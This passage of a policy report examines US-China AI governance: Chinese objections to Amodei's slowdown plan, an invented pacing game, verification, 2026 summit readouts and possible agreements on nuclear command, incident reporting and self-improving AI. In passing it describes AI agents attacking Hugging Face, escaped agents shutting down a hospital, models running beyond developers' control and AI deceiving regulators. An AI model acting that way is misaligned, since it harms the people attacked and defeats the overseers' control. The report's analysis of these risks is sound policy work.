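More people may have agreed in private. Global Times chose which experts to quote, and a Chinese scientist who publicly supported Amodei would have been siding with someone who wanted to keep chips from Chinese laboratories.

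Some Americans were suspicious of Amodei's motives too, and Global Times borrowed some of its criticism from them. One was the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei wanted to end open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

### Defining risk as a form of power

A year before Amodei's essay, Tsinghua University researcher Dong had offered a more general reason for suspicion in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong asked why experts keep agreeing at conferences about the dangers of AI and then go home to compete, and answered that countries also compete over who gets to define the danger.

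Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, in the way that engineers can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon. Each side can therefore define the danger in a way that suits it. Dong writes that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe's talk of trustworthy AI builds on its experience of regulating data. Companies do the same when they emphasise the safety problems they are best at solving.

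Dong's commentary and the replies of September 2026 suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion, although none of these authors sets out the whole of it:

1. Whoever defines the main risk of AI has great influence over the rules.
2. The companies and countries that lead in AI wrote the definition behind the call to slow down.
3. Export controls show that they intend to keep China behind.
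4. A pause on their terms would therefore make their lead permanent.

The first premise is convincing. If governments agreed to restrict "dangerous" models, which companies the rule hurt most would depend on which danger it addressed. One real danger is that anyone could download and alter a model, and a rule against that would mainly hurt Chinese companies, which often publish their models. Another is that a company could run thousands of copies of a model internally before outsiders had tested it. Restricting models for that reason would hurt the leading American companies first.

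The same reasoning applies to China. Dong includes China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" among the competing narratives and says that it challenges Western dominance. Chen Yixin's list of risks, which treats American export controls as a danger, also suits China's interests.

The second premise is only half true. Americans did write this remedy. Amodei's plan would let companies in democracies agree on standards before China joined, and METR, the evaluator he names, is American. But the idea of this danger did not come from them alone, since I. J. Good and Huang Tiejun had both described self-improving machines without working for any of these companies.

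There is good evidence for the third premise, at least about Anthropic. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's success made export controls "even more existentially important", as ChinaTalk noted when interviewing him. Anthropic has also described a good future for 2028 in which the United States tightens the controls and democracies set the rules for AI. It thinks safety talks with China would be most likely to succeed in that future. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic wants to negotiate after China has fallen further behind. The controls may also give researchers more time for safety work, but they are still meant to keep China behind.

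The conclusion also assumes that China would slow down. If an American company with a nine-month lead spent three extra months on its next model while its Chinese rivals kept going, its lead would shrink to six months. A pause preserves the lead only if both sides pause, and export controls could increase the lead. The Chinese objection is therefore much stronger against Amodei's whole package than against a slowdown alone.

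Noahpinion argues that the companies are sincere because the slowdown they are asking for would let competitors catch up and reduce their profits. This would be more persuasive if Amodei had offered to slow down alone. He writes that a coordinated slowdown could preserve companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. The only step Anthropic took by itself was to let evaluators in, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

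A better reply, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that the danger may be real even if Amodei's terms are unfair to China. Dong accepts this in noting that calling a risk "constructed" does not deny its reality. An AI that escaped from an American laboratory could reach China whether or not Americans had exaggerated the risk to raise money. Chinese official documents already describe loss of control in their own terms. China could therefore reject Amodei's definition and his export controls and still propose a slowdown on different conditions. The September replies called for cooperation but did not specify what conditions China would accept.

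*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Doing so jointly would partly answer the first premise. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Falcucci proposes starting from what both countries stand to lose, and doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

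Dong prefers to let several models of governance compete and learn from each other. That could work well for rules about hiring software, where one country's mistake mostly hurts its own people. It is riskier for an AI that can copy itself abroad, because every country would suffer if the weakest governance model failed.

### A pacing game

Dong asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential. A simple game can illustrate one possible answer, in which no one needs to be lying. The game is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration, not estimates of what either government believes.

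Countries X and Y each decide whether to pace their AI development or race. Leaving catastrophe aside, they score these points, with X's score first:

| | Y paces | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does best if it races while the other slows down, but both do better if they both slow down than if they both race. Even leaving aside the danger of AI, this is *neijuan* (self-defeating competition).

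Racing also risks a catastrophe that would lower each country's score by 10 points. Each country makes its own estimate, *q*, of the chance of catastrophe if one country races, and assumes that the chance doubles if both do. It therefore subtracts 10*q* from its score if one country races and 20*q* if both do.

A country can now work out its best reply to the other:

- If the other paces, it gets 3 by pacing and 4 − 10*q* by racing. Racing is better if *q* is below 0.1.
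- If the other races, it gets −10*q* by pacing and 2 − 20*q* by racing. Racing is better if *q* is below 0.2.

So a country whose estimate is below 10 per cent always races, and one whose estimate is above 20 per cent always paces. A country whose estimate is in between paces only if the other country does.

Suppose X puts the risk at 15 per cent and Y at 2 per cent, perhaps because Y's engineers expect AI to develop more slowly. Y races whatever X does. X would score −1.5 by pacing alone and −1 by racing, so it races too. X scores −1 and Y scores 1.6, although each would have scored 3 if both had paced. X sincerely fears a catastrophe and still helps to make it more likely, so American companies' continued racing does not prove that their warnings are insincere.

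The result also depends on the value of winning. In an interview with Thompson, Matt Sheehan says the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but doubts that superintelligence would give the winner a "decisive strategic advantage". If racing alone were worth 3.1 points instead of 4, Y would score 2.9 by racing while X paced, and 3 by pacing too. Y would then be willing to pace if X did, even if it feared AI no more than before.

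Real countries do not have a single value of *q*. Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei called the possibility that China might not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. But Trump considered the danger exaggerated. If his view decides American policy, both countries may have a low *q* and race for much the same reason.

### What verification can fix

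If both countries estimate the risk at 15 per cent, verification could solve the whole problem. Neither would want to cheat, because each gets 3 points if both pace and 2.5 if it races alone. Each would race only if it suspected the other of racing, and inspectors could remove that suspicion.

When Y puts the risk at only 2 per cent, it has a reason to cheat, because racing alone would bring it 3.8 points and keeping the agreement would bring it 3. Verification can still help if it is fast enough. Suppose that points and risks build up evenly over a year, and that X starts racing as soon as it catches Y. If inspectors need three months to catch Y, it averages about 2.2 points over the year and loses by cheating. If they need nine months, it averages about 3.3 and gains by cheating. This assumes that a few months of racing alone do not give Y a lasting advantage. An intelligence explosion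 might give it one, and then even fast inspectors could be too late.

The threat to start racing again must also be believable. If X put the risk at 25 per cent and Y cheated, X would score −2.5 by pacing and −3 by racing, so it would keep pacing. Y could then race without X racing in response, and would have no reason to sign. The more frightened country has the weaker bargaining position, unless it can punish cheating in another way, such as cutting off trade.

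Real inspectors would have a harder job than those in the game. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and many chips, which are difficult to hide, but a small team that finds a more efficient way to train models leaves much less to inspect. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules, as The Indian Express quotes him in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But an American evaluator with an employee's access to DeepSeek would also see its trade secrets, and a Chinese evaluator would see those of Anthropic, which has accused Chinese companies of copying its models.

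Y may trust the inspectors completely and still reject an agreement because it objects to the terms. Suppose Y believes that pacing would lock in its inferiority, and therefore values joint pacing at 1.5 points instead of 3. It expects 1.6 points from a race, so it refuses even a deal that nobody could break.

Two other changes could persuade Y to accept the enforceable deal. One is better evidence of danger. Y would accept if its estimate of the risk rose from 2 per cent to just over 2.5 per cent, though the estimate would have to rise much further if Y valued pacing at only half a point. Joint tests could provide such evidence, especially if Chinese scientists ran them on Chinese models.

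The other change would be for X to offer Y better terms. X gains 4 points when the two countries move from racing to pacing, so it could give some of them up. If relaxing its export controls lowered X's value for joint pacing to 2 but raised Y's to 2.5, both would prefer pacing to racing.

Amodei, however, thinks the export controls help make slowing down safe, because they protect the lead that gives American companies time. Bauschard warns that if the American lead became very large, China could decide it was running out of time and act, for instance against Taiwan. A trade of chips for verified restraint would have to overcome both fears. Anthropic cannot offer such a trade itself, because the American government decides which chips China may buy.

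## Talks between Washington and Beijing

Only governments could make a deal that trades chips for verified restraint, and by late 2026 Washington and Beijing were far from one. They had agreed to discuss AI, to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, and to keep humans in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. After most meetings, each government publishes its own account, called a readout. Comparing the two shows what both sides accept and what only one reports.

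### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with more than two dozen other governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the declaration as covering human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. It was broad enough to include almost any official's concerns, and it required no action from those who signed. Six months later, at the next summit in Seoul, China did not join the governments' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' pledges.

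In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI. They discussed the risks of AI, global governance and "issues of mutual concern", according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026). Both governments called the talks constructive but issued no joint statement. In their own accounts, the Americans stressed that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese stressed that they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

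In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a much narrower principle, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in a sentence of their readouts, in nearly the same words. The agreement was not a treaty and had no means of verification, but it was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

Shortly before the summit of September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the two governments had held no formal AI dialogue since Geneva, while accidents involving frontier systems had become more common. She saw talks as a way to manage shared risks and keep competition from turning into a crisis, but did not expect them to end the rivalry.

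### Restarting the talks in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

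According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators gave a different reason for Washington's interest in AI talks. They said Washington feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. But the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue two months before the conference, which counts against this explanation.

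China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the September summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had talked about a formal way to communicate about dangers. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, his examples were agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Someone could worry about both without believing that AI might end humanity.

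One advantage of holding AI talks alongside trade talks is that officials who bargain over tariffs are used to exchanging concessions, which a deal on chips would need. But few of them could judge whether a model's test results are alarming, so they would have to bring engineers.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The American record is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's lines on AI. The Chinese record is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items.

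| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two sides agreed on a dialogue, a date and a channel, but not on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI" in its own text.

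This difference is harmless as long as everyone remembers that by "SI" Trump means AI in general. Read literally, the term would rule out any "SI incident" so far, because nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, while an "AI incident" could include a delivery robot knocking over a cyclist. Neither text defines a reportable incident or names the officials who will run the channel.

In his own remarks at the White House, Xi said that AI's development should always be "under human control". That phrase is not in the Chinese list of eight outcomes or in the American lines on AI that The Korea Times quotes, so his call was a statement of Chinese policy, not a recorded agreement. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*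 (2026).

Chinese accounts also differ from one another. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that the two presidents agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together. But in the foreign ministry's account of the talks, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi said that they should do this. The eight outcomes don't include it either, so Trump may have listened without agreeing.

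One small change of wording concerns political power. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had put "respect" in front of those two words. Wang Yi said this includes respect for each country's choice of social system and for the other side's core interests. The White House accepted the word but not necessarily his explanation. Beijing could still appeal to "respect" as Wang explained it if an American chatbot spread criticism of the Communist Party in China.

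The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country that is leading doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi had taken the opposite position on sharing technology, saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. Because Trump had ruled out both a slowdown and sharing technology, warnings about accidents were one of the few things the two countries could still agree on.

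### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in November, Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

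The last phrase could have come from a Chinese essay on *zhutixing* (subjectivity). It shows that Bessent, a senior American official, finds the idea of human judgment useful when talking about China, but it is weak evidence of policy because he did not say which decisions people must make themselves.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Bessent's department had helped to draft them. The department was therefore preparing to cooperate with China on AI safety while helping to limit China's access to AI chips. Many officials in Washington consider these aims compatible because they see both as protection from danger, but the chip rules themselves look like a danger in Beijing,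 where Chen Yixin's list of risks includes American export controls.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Almost everything known about their discussion of AI comes from the Chinese side. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump wanted wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, whose account closely follows the Chinese readout. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* noted that the White House had not yet released a readout, and that chips appeared in neither the Chinese readout nor Trump's opening remarks.

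Trump's reported wish for cooperation is compatible with his vow that week to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI, because a private warning from one government to another creates no rules for companies. But without an official American summary of the talks, outsiders can't tell whether he offered anything more specific.

It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. The Korea Times had assumed in September that "next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange was a short conversation between them. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods suggests a meeting of officials or experts, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one.

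### China's route through the United Nations

China also pursues AI governance through international organisations. In 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly. At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". The United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

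Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among the countries that signed the founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These countries have good reasons to want a say, since they will mostly use AI that others have built. They could also help in an emergency. If an escaped AI agent rented servers in Vietnam, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would be of little use unless someone also contacted the Vietnamese government.

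An organisation like this could not restrain frontier AI on its own, because the leading laboratories are in the United States and China. Many of its members may also care more about getting access to AI than about slowing it down. American officials have reason to distrust it, since China proposed it and Iran is a member.

The two routes could still support each other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before opening it to other countries in 1968. But the treaty lets a few states keep weapons that all other members must give up. China presents itself as a defender of developing countries, so it would find it awkward to propose such an unequal arrangement for AI.

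### Which topics looked most promising

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which talks could succeed. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people.

Bilingual researchers went through the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance. For each topic, they rated the overlap between the two countries as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence showed different understandings or priorities.

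| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; simulated attacks |
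| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agreed more about the risks than about how to address them. For example, both worried that users know too little about AI systems, but their disclosure rules had little in common.

Chinese and American documents agreed on some dangerous capabilities much more than others. Overlap was fairly strong on chemical and biological weapons. On models that copy themselves or evade human control, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in American documents. Frameworks from TC260, a Chinese committee, have since reduced that gap. The committee published the first of them a few months after the study's documents were collected.

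The two sets of documents are also less comparable than they appear in the table. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. So the study partly compares Chinese companies with a former American administration. Two researchers rated each topic separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but did not publish how often they disagreed.

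Their main recommendation has held up better than their evidence. They wanted official talks to cover tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and ways to keep advanced AI away from dangerous non-state groups. Bessent listed similar subjects in 2026. They suggested leaving ordinary product safety to standards bodies, and newer ideas, such as thresholds for computing power, to unofficial dialogues. They also warned that the subjects countries already agree on are not necessarily the most worth discussing.

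### Scientists' dialogues

Unofficial meetings between citizens of rival countries are called Track II diplomacy. Henry Kissinger discussed the risks of AI with Xi in 2023, decades after leaving office. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Their first statement, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated action. A later one, from Beijing in 2024, set "red lines" that included AI deceiving regulators and AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help.

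These statements are more precise than anything the two governments have signed. Scientists can discuss a red line without committing their countries to stop at it, and can admit to problems that an official would have to deny. But this freedom also makes the statements weaker, because the companies that might cross the line haven't promised anything.

In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two prominent Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi. Five months later he proposed his ban on superintelligence. Such meetings let American politicians hear Chinese concerns without relying on either government's summary, though a senator cannot negotiate for the United States.

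### Must both sides fear the same thing?

Some people think that China and the United States cannot cooperate on AI safety until they agree on what the danger is, and there are good arguments for this view. No agreement can cover every case, so officials have to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is harder if they disagree about the danger. A government will also find it hard to keep a demanding promise if it never believed in the danger, and each side may suspect that the other says it is afraid only to hide a wish to win.

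The opposing view is that governments can agree on a measure for different reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain described how people with hostile beliefs could agree on a list of human rights, as long as nobody asked them why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". Courts and parliaments reach them all the time, because a majority can support a law without agreeing on its justification.

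Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear explosions. The two governments had opposing political beliefs but shared an idea of the danger. The example suggests that rivals may need to agree on what event they want to prevent, even if they disagree on how it ranks among their fears.

Four possible agreements put this to the test.

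### Nuclear command

People with different concerns could support the 2024 statement from Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American general might fear that Chinese software will mistake a missile test for an attack, and a Chinese general might fear the same of American software. A writer on *zhutixing* (human agency) might say that nobody should let a machine make so grave a decision. A Party official might object that an AI able to launch missiles would hold a power that belongs to the leadership.

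Washington and Beijing could easily agree to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control because the agreement requires very little of them. Presidents do not usually want to give away their greatest power, so neither side has much reason to cheat. The phrase "human control" is also clear in this case, since launching a nuclear weapon is a single act and people understand what it means for a person to order it.

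The phrase obscures a disagreement about what happens before the order. Suppose an AI warning system gives a 99 per cent probability that 40 missiles are on their way, and a president has ten minutes to respond. He orders a counterattack. A human made the decision, as promised, but he had no time to form his own judgment. He is in much the same position as the judge who signs whatever sentence the software suggests.

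The two countries could go further and promise that people will confirm any AI warning with a separate source, such as radar, before a president acts on it. They could again do so for different reasons. The obstacle would be secrecy, because to prove they had kept the promise, they would have to reveal how their warning systems work.

### Incident reporting

The two governments' different reasons for pursuing AI safety cause more trouble for the incident channel, because the governments could disagree about what counts as an incident. If someone used an American model to make 10,000 fake videos about a failing bank in Chengdu, the Ministry of State Security would consider this an attack on political security and expect Washington to act at once. Washington would see fraud, or perhaps free speech, and would not think it warranted using the emergency line.

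The governments could avoid this by listing events that engineers can observe:

- An AI agent has entered a computer in the other country without permission.
- A model is running somewhere its developer cannot stop it.
- Someone has stolen a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

An American who fears a machine takeover and a Chinese official who fears for the power grid would both want to hear about these events, even if they disagree about what is most frightening about them. The phrase "serious incident" is useful for starting the talks, but a duty officer who has to act quickly needs the list of specific events.

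Even a good list would not ensure fast warnings. OpenAI's own security alert came about a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government could hardly have warned Beijing in the first week. Each country would also need to make its companies report quickly, and to protect engineers who bring bad news.

The government receiving a warning has to decide whether to believe it. If American AI agents shut down a hospital in Wuhan, Washington could say that they had escaped from a test, but a government that had attacked deliberately might say the same. Washington would have to supply evidence, such as the agents' records and the network addresses they were using.

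The two armed forces have a more developed system for accidents at sea and in the air. They have written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and they review every year how well each side followed them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI channel could copy this system, with a yearly review of which warnings each side sent and which it should have sent.

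### Biological misuse

Neither government wants terrorists to make a virus, so their reasons are almost the same, but they have described the danger differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order framed the danger as a question of how much an AI would add to what a person could already do with the internet.

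These descriptions lead to different tests. A Chinese examiner might ask a model 500 forbidden questions and pass it if it refuses them all. An American examiner might give one group of biology students the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. A model that passed the Chinese test by refusing every forbidden question could still fail the American one by helping the first group through 40 innocent-looking steps.

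Here the two sides need a shared understanding of how the harm happens, which scientists could probably supply. They do not need to agree on what matters most in life. Sharing tests would be harder, because a detailed test of whether a model can help to build a weapon may contain part of the instructions for building one, and a rival would learn from the results what the model can do.

Some measures avoid this difficulty. Both countries could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences. Officials could support that rule because they worry about terrorists who use chatbots, terrorists who don't, or careless laboratories, and it would work equally well in each case.

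### A limit on self-improving AI

The term "human control" is least useful in the hardest case, a limit on AI that builds better AI. The scientists in Beijing wanted people to approve any self-improvement. Suppose an AI proposes 300 changes to its successor every day and one engineer approves them all. Like the clerk with 400 loan decisions, she would have no time to form a view on any change, but her company could say that a person controls the process. Both governments could therefore sign a text requiring "human approval" and let their laboratories carry on as before.

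A stricter text would have to specify how many changes a person can review, how well that person must understand them and how much computing power the AI may use. The 2025 study found weak overlap on limits to computing power. Obeying such limits would also require large sacrifices, and a government that thinks the danger is very low would gain by cheating, as the pacing game showed. Belief in the danger therefore matters far more for a stricter text than for nuclear command.

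China could agree to trade restraint for chips without sharing that belief, but the deal would last only as long as the chips kept coming. The American chip rules of 16 November moved away from such a deal.

The two governments could also want conflicting limits because their motives differ. In the nuclear case, four people with different motives supported the same sentence. Here, an American official who wanted to keep his country's lead could favour a ban on publishing powerful models, while a Chinese official who wanted to catch up could favour a cap on the chips used for automated research. Both could endorse "human control" for years without agreeing on either rule.
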